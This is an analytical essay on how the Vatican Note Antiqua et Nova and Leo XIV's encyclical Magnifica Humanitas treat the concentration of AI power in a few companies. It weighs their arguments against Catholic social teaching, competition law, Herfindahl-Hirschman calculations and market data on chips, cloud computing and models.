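# The Vatican Note Antiqua et Nova on the Concentration of AI Power in a Few Companies

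## What the Vatican Note says about a few companies controlling AI

*Antiqua et Nova*, Latin for "ancient and new", is a Vatican Note on how artificial intelligence relates to human intelligence. Two departments of the Vatican's central administration, the Dicastery for Culture and Education and the Dicastery for the Doctrine of the Faith, published it on 28 January 2025. Most of its 117 paragraphs discuss what Christian thinkers have meant by intelligence, why a machine that imitates its results does not think, and how people should use such machines in hospitals, schools, workplaces and war. Only paragraph 53 and one sentence of paragraph 64 address the power of the companies that supply AI. In these passages the Catholic Church takes a position on whether it matters that so few companies control the technology, a question that competition regulators and AI researchers also debate.

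Four officials signed the Note: Cardinals Víctor Manuel Fernández and José Tolentino de Mendonça, who head the two dicasteries, and their secretaries, Monsignor Armando Matteo and Bishop Paul Tighe. Its closing lines record that Pope Francis approved it at an audience on 14 January 2025 and ordered its publication. The Note is therefore official Catholic teaching, but it ranks below an encyclical, a letter in which a pope teaches the whole Church under his own signature. Francis's successor, Leo XIV, signed an encyclical on AI, *Magnifica Humanitas*, on 15 May 2026, according to Omnes' *«Magnifica humanitas». Full text of the first encyclical of Leo XIV* (2026). In his covering letter to the bishops, Leo XIV (2026) asked them to help him carry "our Magisterium", the Church's teaching, to the world. Where the two texts differ, a Catholic reader would give the encyclical more weight.

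### Paragraph 53 and its neighbours

Paragraph 53 is in a part of the Note headed "AI and Society". The Note has just acknowledged that AI could improve farming and education and help organisations find people in need. Paragraph 52 turns to possible harms, quoting Francis's claim that digital technologies seem to have increased inequality, both in wealth and in "access to political and social influence". It adds that AI could create new forms of poverty and worsen existing inequalities. Paragraph 53 opens with "Moreover", presenting the power of companies as another way AI can work against people's good.

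In the first of the paragraph's four sentences, *Antiqua et Nova* says that the concentration of power over "mainstream AI applications" in a few powerful companies "raises significant ethical concerns". This is fairly mild by the Note's standards. Elsewhere it calls passing AI off as a person for fraudulent purposes "a grave ethical violation" and surveillance that benefits a few at the expense of the many "unjustifiable". It does not condemn concentration in those terms, and it accuses no company of wrongdoing. It also refers only to applications, the products that people use, and not to the models, chips and data centres underneath.

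Antiqua et Nova says that "the inherent nature of AI systems" worsens the problem of a few companies holding power over AI, because no single individual can fully oversee the huge datasets that go into these systems. "This lack of well-defined accountability" creates a risk that someone could manipulate AI for "personal or corporate gain", or to turn public opinion in favour of a particular industry. The Note attributes this capacity to "such entities", which must mean the companies. It says they follow their own interests and could exercise "forms of control as subtle as they are invasive" to manipulate consciences and the democratic process.

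In paragraph 54, the dicasteries add a danger that has less to do with companies. They fear that AI will feed what Francis called the "technocratic paradigm", the habit of treating every problem as one that technology alone can solve, and that efficiency will push human dignity aside as a result. Many small firms could share that outlook as easily as a few large ones. Paragraph 55 gives the standard for judging AI throughout the passage, which is that it should serve the common good. The dicasteries define the common good, in the words of the Second Vatican Council of the 1960s, as the social conditions that allow people, as groups and as individuals, to reach their fulfilment more fully and easily.

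Paragraph 64, on the economy, raises a different concern about these companies. Because a few corporations hold the applications, the dicasteries write, it is possible that only those corporations would gain from the value AI creates, and not the businesses that use it. A supplier that can charge its business customers most of what AI saves them will do so through ordinary pricing, without manipulating anyone, and the harm falls on firms rather than citizens. The dicasteries call this "a first real critical point" about AI in the economy, but they present it only as a possibility and cite no evidence on prices and profits to show whether it has happened.

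### The argument as premises

Laid out in steps, paragraph 53 comes to this:

1. A few companies control the mainstream AI applications.
2. Nobody can fully oversee the data behind an AI system, so it is unclear who answers for what the system does.
3. The companies act in their own interests.
4. They have the means to manipulate public opinion and the democratic process.

From these premises, the dicasteries conclude that the concentration is an ethical problem. Unlike the others, the premise about data does not depend on how many companies there are. A start-up with five employees that trains a model on text from the web cannot read all that text either. If it builds instead on an open-weight model, whose trained parameters another developer has published for others to run and modify, it may not even know what the training data were. Splitting up the large companies or helping new ones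 to enter would not solve this problem, and would add more datasets that nobody had inspected. Outside audits of the data would help more, as would a law settling who is liable when a system causes harm.

A more generous reading of the sentence is that the oversight problem could aggravate concentration, as the dicasteries say it does, through scale. A hidden fault in a system that hundreds of millions of people use reaches all of them at once, and they may have few alternatives. That seems right, but on this reading the harm comes from the number of users and their lack of choice, and the fault could occur in anyone's system.

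Accountability also depends less on oversight than it may seem. No single person oversees everything in a large bank or hospital, yet courts still hold banks and hospitals responsible. The Note makes the point better in paragraph 44, which explains that very deep neural networks, the layered statistical models behind most current AI, make it hard to see how a system reached its answer and therefore who is responsible when that answer does damage. It recommends that ultimate responsibility rest with the human decision-makers, with accountability at each stage of the process. If institutions can arrange that, unclear accountability is a gap that lawmakers have so far left open rather than something inherent in AI, as paragraph 53 suggests it is.

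Small companies can be as self-interested as large ones, but large ones reach more people. A company whose chatbot has a few thousand users cannot turn an election, while one whose assistant answers the questions of half a country might at least try. So the case against concentration in particular rests mostly on the first premise, that few companies hold the applications, and the last, that holding them gives the power to manipulate. More competitors would reduce each company's reach, although smaller firms might not manipulate their users any less. Researchers can test the last premise by experiment, but paragraph 53 supports it with a quotation.

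### Where the borrowed words come from

The phrase about subtle and invasive control is older than the AI products that the Note discusses. Footnote 105 gives the source as paragraph 89 of *Christus Vivit*, a letter that Francis addressed to young people in March 2019, and adds that Francis was himself quoting the final document of a synod, an assembly of bishops, that had met in Rome the October before to discuss the young. (The footnote also refers to an address by Benedict XVI, which it dates to 2017, four years after he resigned. The volume it cites is from 2007.)

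In paragraph 24 of the synod's document (Holy See Press Office, 2018), under the heading "The dark side of the internet", the bishops refer to "huge economic interests operating in the digital world". The passage is about social media and does not mention AI. The bishops write that many platforms bring together people who already think alike and shield them from debate, that these closed circuits spread fake news, and that people lose their reputations in summary trials online. Paragraph 23 covers loneliness, cyber-bullying, pornography and gambling, and paragraph 22 praises social networks as a public square.

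Francis kept the context when he adopted the sentence. Bill Schmitt (2019) quotes it in full in a commentary titled *Christus Vivit*, including its opening reminder that "it should not be forgotten" that such interests exist. The Holy See Press Office's *Working Summary of the post-Synodal Apostolic Exhortation of the Holy Father Francis* (2019) also places it in a discussion of the digital world, next to false information and prejudice. The dicasteries changed the sentence in 2025, replacing the "huge economic interests" with the AI companies.

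The substitution has some basis, since some of the companies that ran the large platforms in 2018 also build AI. But the bishops were concerned with how platforms select what appears in a person's feed, and a chatbot that answers questions or drafts text would have to influence people in some other way. The bishops offered no evidence for their claim about platforms, and the Note offers none for applying it to AI. The quotation shows that the Church has worried about this kind of power for some years, but it doesn't support the premise that AI companies have it.

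Much the same happened with the claim about inequality in paragraph 52. Footnote 103 cites Francis (2023), *Address of His Holiness Pope Francis to Participants in the "Minerva Dialogues"*, a speech to an annual meeting in Rome of scientists, engineers, business leaders and Church officials. The meeting discussed AI among other subjects, but the cited sentence is about digital technologies in general. Francis said that "evidence to date suggests" they had increased inequality, without saying which evidence. The dicasteries are suitably cautious in inferring from this only that AI *could* make inequality worse.

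Antiqua et Nova leaves out the most relevant part, though. Directly afterwards, Francis asked whether national and international institutions can hold technology companies accountable for the social and cultural effects of their products. That question would have suited paragraph 53 better than the sentence about datasets. It treats the problem as a weakness of institutions rather than part of the nature of AI, and it makes clear why size matters, since a government may well find a very large company harder to supervise than a small one.

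### How the passage reached readers

The National Catholic Reporter, an American newspaper, based its headline on paragraph 53. White's *Vatican warns against AI being controlled by powerful companies* quotes the paragraph's first sentence, inserts "it cautions", and continues with the third, which begins "This lack of well-defined accountability". It omits the second sentence, about datasets, without an ellipsis, so "this lack" can refer only to the concentration of power in a few companies. Readers of the article would gather that accountability is missing because so few companies are in control, and might reasonably conclude that more competition would restore it. In the Note, accountability is missing because nobody can oversee the data.

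The cut is easy to make because Antiqua et Nova itself treats the two problems together, and the shortened version is arguably neater than the original. CathNews, an Australian Catholic news site, joined the same two sentences in the same way, crediting the National Catholic Reporter.

White attributes the words to "the document", not to Francis, and names the two dicasteries. CathNews does the same. Six years earlier, an Agence France-Presse story in the Manila Bulletin, *Pope warns against hate fomenting fake news* (2019), had reported the borrowed phrase as a warning from the pope about the internet. That was fair, because Francis had signed *Christus Vivit*. Crediting him with all of paragraph 53 would be a mistake, because he approved the note but did not issue it.

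Not everyone saw concentration as the main news. Andrea Tornielli's (2025) editorial *AI*, in the Vatican's own newspaper, L'Osservatore Romano, covered the Note's teaching on moral responsibility, work, falsified content, surveillance and weapons without mentioning the handful of companies. Tighe, one of the four signatories, told Vatican News that he hoped the Note "takes a middle ground" and avoids "apocalyptic visions". White quotes this interview but opens by describing the Note as sounding the alarm, which is stronger than the tone Tighe hoped for.

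### What the Note leaves out, and what it asks for

The Note presents it as common knowledge that a few companies are in control. It names no AI company, gives no market shares or other figures about the industry, and does not use the words "monopoly" or "antitrust". The dicasteries do not say which applications count as mainstream, how many companies make "a few", or what would have to change for the concern to no longer apply. Nor do they ask whether a small number of developers might have advantages, such as being easier to supervise. The Vatican is familiar with the industry, having worked with Cisco, IBM and Microsoft on the ethics of AI, as White mentions.

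Alexander Filipović, professor of social ethics at the University of Vienna, objects to a different omission in an essay also titled *Antiqua et nova*. He likes the Note on the whole, especially its account of human beings as bodily and social creatures. He calls the observation in paragraph 53 valid but asks what can be done about it, and how societies could democratise AI or make it a public good. He finds no political perspective in the document and no account of how to get from ethics to the design of systems, and he regrets that it passes over the debate on global regulation. Francis had called for a binding international treaty on AI in his World Day of Peace message for 2024, and the dicasteries cite that message repeatedly without repeating the call, which supports Filipović's point about regulation.

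Paragraph 46 of the Note calls for regulation that holds "all legal entities" accountable for how they use AI and for the consequences, with safeguards for transparency and privacy. Read strictly, this is a demanding rule because it would cover both the company that builds a system and the business or public office that uses it. Paragraph 65 encourages a variety of economic and financial institutions, on the ground that variety helps the real economy through crises. Paragraph 110 calls for responses "at all levels of society", from users and families through companies and governments to international organisations, each acting at its proper level. It invokes subsidiarity, the Catholic principle that higher bodies should support the decisions of people closer to a matter and not replace them.

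These requests address the four premises unevenly. The rule on legal entities would resolve most of the worry about unclear accountability if governments enforced it. It might also deter manipulation, provided someone could prove the manipulation had happened. The requests barely address concentration itself. The closest is the call to encourage varied institutions, but that passage is about the economy and finance, and what local communities would lose if dealings became purely digital. Paragraph 110 may even work against the dicasteries on concentration, because it ties the response to a time when the social effects of AI "become clearer". Waiting makes less sense for market power than for a new medical tool whose results nobody can predict, because market power tends to get harder to undo the longer customers have built their work around one supplier.

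Filipović's objection holds for the sentence he quotes but is too sweeping as a judgment of the whole Note. The dicasteries wrote mainly for parents, teachers, pastors and bishops, and they describe their remarks on particular fields as "not exhaustive", which may explain why they went no further. Leo XIV took up the matter again in the encyclical, where, Radio Veritas Asia reports, he treats public oversight of the large technology companies as necessary.

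## The Church's standard for judging economic power

Leo XIV's demand for public oversight rests on Catholic social teaching, the body of papal letters and council documents about work, property and the state. Leo XIII began this teaching with *Rerum Novarum*, his encyclical on industrial workers, on 15 May 1891. Later popes have often added to the teaching on anniversaries of that letter, and Leo XIV signed *Magnifica Humanitas* on its 135th anniversary. In paragraph 96 he lists the principles by which Catholics should judge the concentration of digital power. Of these, the common good, the universal destination of goods and subsidiarity bear most directly on ownership and control.

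The Note's case depends heavily on the danger that companies will manipulate people. We can see what the principles add by imagining a case without that danger, in which a few companies supply nearly all the AI people use, but charge little, tell the truth and do not interfere in elections.

### Three principles and a well-behaved company

Leo XIV starts from the same definition of the common good as the Note, but adds in paragraph 60 that this good is more than a list of social conditions or a sum of individual benefits. It belongs to everyone, and people can achieve it only by collective effort. If everyone in a town gets excellent advice from the same assistant, each of them is better off, and adding up their gains would show no loss. But they had no part in deciding which sources the assistant relies on or how it describes a local dispute. By the pope's definition, a benefit that people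 only receive falls short of the common good. This objection is weak for most products, such as lifts, because nobody expects a say in their design. It is stronger for a product that shapes how people inform themselves and argue with one another.

The universal destination of goods is the principle that the world's goods are meant for everyone, so private property is legitimate but subordinate to that purpose. In paragraph 67 the pope objects to a few people holding such goods "without adequate forms of sharing and access". Low prices partly meet that condition, so a well-behaved company conflicts less with this principle than with the others. But subscribers still depend on the system's owner, who can change the terms next month, and they cannot build another system like it. Paragraph 109 accordingly raises the question of who can train AI models and who is "merely subjected to them". A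 developer that publishes its model's weights does more to meet this standard than one that gives away subscriptions.

The clearest objection to concentrated AI power comes from subsidiarity, the principle that decisions should stay close to the people they affect. If a group of schools adopts an AI tutor whose maker has already decided what it tells twelve-year-olds about war, sex or God, parents and teachers lose a decision that was theirs, even if the maker chose wisely. The number of companies matters less than whether schools have a say in the rules. With ten suppliers, schools could choose between sets of rules but would have no say in any of them. A single supplier that let schools write their own rules would conflict with subsidiarity much less.

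### The precedent of 1931

In *Quadragesimo Anno*, published during the Great Depression and forty years after *Rerum Novarum*, Pius XI (1931) condemned a "despotic economic dictatorship" in the hands of a few. Many of these few were trustees and managing directors who invested other people's money, and the strongest of them controlled credit. Because businesses need to borrow, whoever grants the loans can decide which businesses survive. In these paragraphs the pope objects to the lenders' control over something that everyone else needs, not to how much they charge. The same reasoning applies fairly easily to computing power, which anyone who wants to train a large model must buy or rent.

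Pius XI blamed the concentration of economic power on unlimited competition, which lets only the strongest survive, who are often the least scrupulous. He argued that the winners then fight for control of the State, to use its authority in their economic struggles, and that states in turn use economic power against one another. "Free competition has destroyed itself," he wrote. His account is too sweeping as a general law, because many trades stay competitive for generations, but it fits better where size brings a lasting advantage. It also explains why he did not see more competition as the cure.

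Pius XI wanted public authority to keep competition within limits and, even more, to bring the economic dictatorship under control. He wanted employers and workers in each industry to form self-governing, guild-like bodies that put the industry's common interests first. He held that the State could rightly reserve certain kinds of property to itself when owning them gave too much power to leave in private hands. Above all, he called for a reform of morals. The guild proposal has held up least well. He described a system of official syndicates that forbade strikes, evidently that of Fascist Italy, and saw advantages in it, though he also reported fears that the State was substituting itself for free activity.

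The same letter contains the classic statement of subsidiarity. Pius XI called it a "grave evil" to assign to a higher association what smaller ones can do, and he wanted the State to leave lesser matters to them so that it could do its own work better. He thought the State could do less and still keep powerful financiers in check.

### From a concern to a doctrine of ownership

Antiqua et Nova discusses who controls the mainstream AI applications. Leo XIV is also concerned with what those applications depend on. In paragraph 67 he counts patents, algorithms, digital platforms, technological infrastructure and data among the goods meant for everyone, and in paragraph 95 he raises concern about control of computing power. A company that has never misused its data might therefore still hold it in a way that Catholic teaching considers unjust.

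The pope needs more argument than he gives for extending the teaching from land to algorithms. The older teaching begins with God giving the earth to the whole human race, and no landowner made the soil. But engineers made the algorithms, and their employers paid them in the hope of owning the result. On the other hand, a company that shares an algorithm loses only its lead over competitors and can keep using the algorithm, unlike a farmer, who has less land to use after sharing a field. Data is the pope's best example. Paragraph 108 describes it as the product of many contributors, and AI companies did not write most of the text they used to train their models. Computing power is his hardest case, because someone had to pay for the chips and a chip in use for one job cannot do another.

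In paragraph 71 he writes that the highest level in the digital world "is not the State" but the large economic and technological actors, who set the conditions for access, the rules of visibility and people's economic opportunities. If a company takes the place of a higher authority, it owes the people below it some of what a government would owe them, such as reasons for its decisions and a hearing. In paragraph 72 he asks States and transnational institutions to set fair rules, so that schools, universities, religious bodies and local associations have a say in how companies run platforms and use data.

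Paragraph 95 also strengthens a weak step in the Note's argument. The dicasteries blamed unclear accountability on the size of datasets, but Leo XIV blames the concentration of power, which he says "tends to become opaque and evade public oversight". If he is right, the number of companies does matter. Researchers could test his claim, for example by comparing what large and small developers disclose, but he cites no such comparison.

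In paragraph 107 he addresses the well-behaved company almost directly, writing that a more moral AI is not enough if a few people determine its morality. He refers to "the new monopolies of AI" in paragraph 109, and in paragraph 110 he calls for "disarming" AI, which includes freeing it from "monopolistic control" and from the race for commercial or geopolitical dominance. These paragraphs name no company and give no market shares. He uses "monopoly" as a moral description, and a court would require much more evidence before applying the term.

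### Which remedies could become law

The pope's remedies are scattered over some forty paragraphs and vary a good deal in how close they are to a legal rule.

| Remedy | Paragraph | Could a legislature enact it now? |
|---|---|---|
| Independent checks | 71, 106 | Yes, once it decides who audits which systems and who sees the results |
| Avenues for recourse | 71 | Yes, as a right to challenge a decision before someone able to change it |
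| Clear responsibility at every stage | 105 | Yes, through rules on liability |
| Transparency about algorithms | 71 | Partly: it can require documents and test results |
| Equitable access to data | 71 | Partly: it must first settle who gets access, at what price, and how to protect privacy |
| Data as a common or shared good | 108 | Not yet: the proposal has no manager and no source of money |
| Freedom from monopolistic control | 110 | No: this is an aim without a method |

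Recourse is the most familiar of these, since European data protection law already lets people contest some decisions that a machine has made alone. Transparency is limited because a law can force a company to publish only what it knows, and Leo XIV acknowledges in paragraph 98 that even the designers of AI systems have a limited understanding of how they work.

He asks people to "think creatively" about shared data but does not elaborate. Catholics have some experience to draw on. An article in Fortune (2026) describes how *Rerum Novarum* inspired experiments in shared ownership. John A. Ryan, an American priest and economist, argued for cooperatives and later advised the New Deal, and another priest founded Mondragon, the Basque network of worker cooperatives that is now the world's largest. A data cooperative would have little bargaining power until a great many people had joined, because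 one person's data is worth almost nothing to an AI developer. Dairy cooperatives don't have this problem, since even one farmer's milk is worth something to the buyer.

Most of the remedies would make powerful companies more accountable without reducing their power. None of the remedies in the table that have a clear legal form would break up a company or block a merger. Leo XIV also does not repeat Pius XI's point about reserving some property to the State, although his statement that data ownership "cannot be left solely in private hands" comes close.

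These measures need capable governments, and the pope has acknowledged that governments are having trouble. In *Address of His Holiness Pope Leo XIV*, Leo XIV (2026) told a network of Catholic legislators on 21 August 2026 that oversight can work at local, national and international levels, and that it should prevent any single ideology or interest from dictating the values in AI systems. He also warned that poorer nations risked becoming increasingly dependent on richer ones, and that innovation could become a vehicle for "economic colonialism". This extends the argument about companies to the countries where they are based.

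A week later, in *Audience with members of the "Institut International des Sciences Administratives"*, Leo XIV (2026) told specialists in public administration that AI tools are concentrated in the hands of major players and that the State "struggles to regulate" them. MercoPress (2026) ran the story under the headline *The Pope says states struggle to control the concentration of artificial intelligence*. Leo did not explain whether governments lack the laws, the staff or the will. The difference matters because a new statute is little help to an agency that cannot hire engineers.

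### The charge that he trusts the State too much

Free-market writers objected within days of publication. In *The Vatican's "AI Monopolies" Talk Risks Encouraging Bad Tech Policy*, written for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, Coniglio (2026) argues that the AI market remains highly competitive. He also argues that the Church has traditionally used subsidiarity to limit the power of the state, not private firms. In support, he quotes *Centesimus Annus*, in which John Paul II wrote that the State should create favourable conditions for free economic activity.

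Coniglio is right about how subsidiarity is usually applied, and paragraph 69 of the encyclical gives much the same history. But Pius XI's wording protects smaller groups from any "greater and higher association", and a company with hundreds of millions of users can reasonably count as one. If the market is as competitive as Coniglio believes, the pope should not speak of monopolies. But his point about subsidiarity would still hold, because rival companies can each impose rules without consulting anyone.

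Others agree that concentrated power is a problem but reject government regulation as the remedy. A writer for the Mises Institute, an American libertarian organisation, considers subsidiarity the only coherent response to concentrated power and concludes that nobody, including legislators, should write the rules for everyone else. The website The Libertarian Catholic quotes paragraphs 68 and 69 as proof that Catholic social teaching is "profoundly anti-statist in its structural logic".

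Those paragraphs do limit the State. Leo XIV writes that it should intervene when necessary without permanently taking over the responsibilities of families and associations, and in paragraph 70 he rejects paternalistic management of society. But paragraph 69 also says that subsidiarity "does not justify the State's disengagement", and it calls public intervention necessary so that other groups can do their work without being stifled. The libertarian reading holds only if one ignores that passage. It is also hard to reconcile with paragraph 71, because a large platform already writes rules for everyone who uses it, and a government that stays away leaves those rules in place. Rowlands (2026), who spoke at the launch of the encyclical, summed up 135 years of the tradition as teaching that neither the market nor the nation-state will save us.

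The libertarians could take a better objection from the popes themselves. Pius XI warned that economic victors try to capture the State, and Leo XIV lists "regulatory influence" among the things that remain in the hands of a few. The largest AI companies would then have reason to capture any regulator set up to control them, and complicated rules might burden their smaller rivals most. Leo's answer is to spread oversight over several levels and give communities a part in it. That might help, but he does not explain how a parish or a town council would stand up to a company that a national government struggles to regulate.

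Another objection is economic. In *Markets, mercy, and true prudence*, Abbott (2026) shares the pope's concern for workers and the poor but replies that good moral ends "do not guarantee sound economic means". According to a paper from the Mercatus Center, a market-oriented research centre in Virginia, the recommended policies could also undermine the goals they serve. This seems fair, particularly for data sharing. If companies must share whatever they collect, some will collect less or invest less, and the paragraphs on data do not address this effect. Paragraph 106 accepts that adopting AI more slowly can be an act of care. This is a moral reason to accept some loss, but the paragraph does not indicate how large the loss would be.

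Some Catholics who favour markets do not read the encyclical as an attack. The Acton Institute, which promotes free markets from a religious standpoint, noted its continuity with earlier popes on work and the role it gives trade unions and other associations. *Reactions to Magnifica Humanitas reveal anxieties of the AI age* (Cusack, 2026) reports the opposite complaint from the New York Times, which found the text "disappointingly mild". That criticism is easier to support than the charge of statism, because few of the encyclical's remedies would reduce any company's size. Risse, a human-rights scholar at Harvard, was more favourable. He had predicted an attempt to do for AI what Leo XIII did for industrial capitalism, and he saw the encyclical as that attempt.

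In *The Catholic Church has had its own governance failures*, Hurley (2026) thinks it is fair to ask whether an institution with such failures should advise others on regulation. He thinks Leo XIV understands these failures, and notes that the pope thanks journalists for helping the Church to reform. The Church does not control journalists, so the example supports the encyclical's case for independent checks.

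### Christopher Olah at the launch

Much of the early argument about the encyclical concerned Christopher Olah, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, who sat on a panel with theologians at its presentation on 25 May 2026. Leo XIV presided in person, which no pope had done before. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported criticism that the Vatican was tacitly approving one of the companies the encyclical warns about. The newspaper still described the text as a broadside against the tech giants and their control over AI, and Religion News Service's *In his first encyclical, Pope Leo XIV says AI must serve humanity* (2026) reported that the pope had taken direct aim at their power.

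Leo XIV (2026), in *Address of the Holy Father Leo XIV*, thanked Olah for coming and called it a sign of hope that people with differences could listen to one another. He had signed the encyclical ten days earlier, so nothing Olah said that day could have softened it, and its objection to a few people determining the morality of AI applies to Anthropic as much as to its competitors. The critics still have a point that a seat on the pope's panel is valuable publicity for a company, and most of the schools and local associations that should be heard according to paragraph 72 will never be offered one.

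## How competition law judges concentration in AI

A competition lawyer who read Leo XIV's phrase "the new monopolies of AI" would first ask which markets are monopolized. In competition law, called antitrust in the United States, a market is a group of products that customers treat as substitutes. A company that supplies most of a country's chatbots may have little power if its users would readily go back to a search engine.

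After defining the market, a court looks for market power, the ability to raise prices, lower quality or exclude rivals without losing enough business to make doing so unprofitable. It then examines how the firm gained or kept that power. In US law, size alone is not an offence. Under the Sherman Act of 1890, a monopolist breaks the law only if it won or protected its position by improper means, such as contracts that stop distributors from carrying a rival's product. A monopolist that won its position only by building a better product may keep it and charge what it likes. The Clayton Act of 1914 also restricts mergers.

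The European Union also allows firms to be dominant but forbids them to abuse their dominance. Abuse can include charging unfair prices, which an American court would usually allow. The EU's Digital Markets Act goes further by imposing a fixed list of duties on "gatekeepers", whether or not anyone has shown harm. The European Commission designates these firms mainly by turnover, market value and number of users. The Act is the part of competition law closest to the Note, because its obligations are based on a firm's size. Its list of services includes search engines, operating systems, virtual assistants and cloud computing, but does not name chatbots.

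### Measuring concentration

Regulators often start with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI), the sum of the squared percentage shares of all the firms in a market. Suppose four companies supply all of a country's chatbots, with shares of 40, 30, 20 and 10 per cent:

40² + 30² + 20² + 10² = 1,600 + 900 + 400 + 100 = 3,000

If the two smallest merge, the index becomes:

40² + 30² + 30² = 1,600 + 900 + 900 = 3,400

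The index rises by 400, which is twice the product of the merging firms' shares (2 × 20 × 10). Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the number of equal-sized firms that would produce the same index, so the merger takes this market from the equivalent of 3.3 firms to 2.9.

Under *Guideline 1* of their 2023 merger guidelines, the Department of Justice and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) presume a merger unlawful if it leaves the index above 1,800 and raises it by more than 100. The chatbot merger far exceeds both limits. It does not meet a second test, for merged firms with more than 30 per cent of the market, because the merged firm's share is exactly 30 per cent. The companies can still rebut the presumption with evidence. But the guidelines give the agencies no reason to act against the four companies before the merger, although an index of 3,000 is already well into the "highly concentrated"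 range.

The previous thresholds were 2,500 and 200 (Congressional Research Service, 2024). Some observers expected the Trump administration to return to them, but the FTC's new chairman, Ferguson (2025), confirmed in *Merger Guidelines*, a memo to staff, that the stricter thresholds remained in effect. In August 2026, Akimitsu (2026) still used 1,800 as the American standard in *Artificial Intelligence*, a study of the industry's supply chain.

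The index treats every company as independent, which is a serious weakness when it is applied to AI. The FTC staff report *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025) examined Microsoft's investment in OpenAI, publicly reported by then as $13.75 billion, and those of Amazon ($8 billion) and Google ($2.55 billion) in Anthropic. The investors received equity and rights to some revenue, and in some cases exclusivity or a say in the developer's decisions. The developers had to spend a large part of the money on their investors' cloud services. The investors also gained access to the developers' confidential technical and financial information while building their own AI models.

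None of this changes the HHI. If the company with 30 per cent in the example bought a large stake in the one with 20, the index would stay at 3,000, while a full merger would raise it to 4,200. How close the market is to the higher figure in practice depends on contracts that outsiders rarely see. The FTC's staff did not assess whether the partnerships were legal. Lina Khan, who chaired the agency at the time, said the report showed how such deals can create lock-in and deprive start-ups of what they need. Ferguson, then an ordinary commissioner, partly dissented.

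Hiring can also take the place of a merger. In *Concentrating Intelligence*, Korinek and Vipra (2024) describe how Microsoft hired the co-founders and most of the staff of the start-up Inflection AI in exchange for a $650 million licensing deal. Inflection continued to exist, so a simple count of firms would have shown no change.

### Are a few companies in control?

Akimitsu provides the most systematic figures for testing the Note's first premise, compiled in July 2026 and mostly describing markets in 2025.

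| Layer | Largest suppliers | HHI |
|---|---|---|
| Machines for printing the most advanced chips | ASML, 100% | 10,000 |
| Advanced chip packaging | TSMC, 90% | 8,100 |
| AI accelerator chips | One firm, about 86% | At least 7,396 (86²) |
| High-bandwidth memory | Top firm, about 57% | 4,174 |
| Cloud computing | Top three, 63% | 1,410 |
| Frontier models, by use | Top firm, 19% | About 1,150 |
| Applications | No comparable figure | None |

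The AI supply chain is much more concentrated towards its physical inputs, and Akimitsu argues that public debate has focused on the wrong end of the chain. The Note seems open to the same criticism because it refers only to applications. Leo XIV's attention to computing power is better placed.

Three companies still dominate cloud computing, though their shares are shifting. *Cloud Market Share Q2 2026* reports that Amazon, Microsoft and Google together took 67 per cent of spending in the second quarter (Haranas, 2026). Even an equal split of that share would put the concentration index near 1,500, and Amazon's lead makes it higher. *Cloud Market Share Q3* reports that Google's third-quarter share was three percentage points higher than a year earlier and Amazon's three points lower (Haranas, 2026). Anthropic and SpaceX entered the top ten for the first time. These changes are evidence of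 rivalry, though mostly among very rich companies.

The low figure for models, which Akimitsu calls a proxy, deserves more suspicion because it probably understates how concentrated everyday use is. It comes from OpenRouter, a service that lets software developers send requests to many companies' models, and its customers can switch between models easily. It leaves out people who use the ChatGPT app or whichever assistant came with their phone. Chinese open-weight models accounted for about 66 per cent of activity on the platform, a share that would be surprising among ordinary users in Europe or America.

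*When Do AI Gains Become Broadly Shareable?* (2025), a paper on taxing the profits of automation, is less reassuring. It places several layers, including "access pathways for frontier models", much closer to concentrated oligopoly than to perfect competition. The two accounts are compatible because developers can choose among a dozen good models while most people encounter AI through a few search engines, office programs and phones. The Note's premise is plausible for applications, the layer it actually names, but it has the least evidence there.

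Akimitsu finds that the HHI for the nationality of frontier developers rose from about 2,977 in 2023 to about 5,539 in 2026, although the latest figure covers only 23 models. The United States and China account for nearly all of this concentration. A user in Kenya or Peru may have many companies to choose from but almost no choice of jurisdiction, which gives some support to the pope's warning about poorer nations' dependence.

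### Why the layers differ

Korinek and Vipra attribute concentration in AI mainly to costs. Training a large model requires enormous upfront spending, while answering each additional question costs little. The developer with the most customers can therefore spread its training costs most widely, an advantage economists call economies of scale. Developers also benefit from economies of scope, because the same model can edit a letter, check computer code and plan a holiday.

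As training costs rise, a market of a given size can support fewer developers. Suppose customers pay $60 billion a year more than it costs to run the models. That could support six developers that each spend $10 billion a year on training. If each developer's training bill triples and the market does not grow, it could support only two. Korinek and Vipra cited an estimate that spending on computing for leading models had been about tripling each year. They expected the market to grow quickly too, and did not claim to know which would grow faster.

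The chip industry has had longer to concentrate. Designing and making the best chips takes huge research budgets and highly specialised machines, and several steps in the supply chain have only one or two capable firms. Entry is harder for a new chipmaker than for a new model developer, who can rent computing power by the hour, because chipmaking depends on manufacturing experience that can take twenty years to build.

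Whether models will go the same way depends partly on user data. If each conversation improves the product, the leader attracts more users, collects more data and extends its lead. *The Economics of Digital Intelligence Capital* (2026) presents a theoretical model in which this feedback, once strong enough, pushes the industry towards a natural monopoly, a market that one firm can serve most cheaply, even if no firm behaves badly. Korinek and Vipra considered user data a real but secondary source of quality, citing work showing that it can even favour firms that are behind if extra data quickly loses its value. They worried more about another loop, in which the developer with the best internal model uses it to build the next one faster.

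The case against alarm over these forecasts rests on what has happened so far. In September 2023 one model, GPT-4, had a clear lead. Korinek and Vipra count 16 developers that had surpassed its original version by November 2024, and the top position had changed hands several times. OpenAI had cut the cost of producing a given amount of text by 92 per cent in under 20 months. Elon Musk's xAI rose from nothing to third place in 17 months. The usage figures from July 2026 are flawed, but they show that developers still have many suppliers, and open-weight models limit what anyone can charge for ordinary tasks.

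This is good evidence against a present monopoly in models. It's weaker evidence about the future, because intense competition can also lead such markets to become concentrated. If prices barely cover running costs, nobody recovers the cost of training, and eventually some investors give up. Korinek and Vipra point out that digital platforms in the early 2000s went through years of losses before a few survivors began to earn monopoly profits. The open-weight models are the best reason to expect a different outcome, provided someone keeps paying to train them.

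### Who is making the money?

*Antiqua et Nova* raises the concern in paragraph 64 that the owners of AI applications would keep the gains at the expense of the businesses using them. The largest visible profits have been further up the supply chain. In the financial year ending January 2025, the chipmaker Nvidia reported net income of $72.9 billion on revenue of $130.5 billion, a margin of about 56%. Anthropic made a loss in 2024 even though its revenue was growing quickly, and computing is one of its largest costs.

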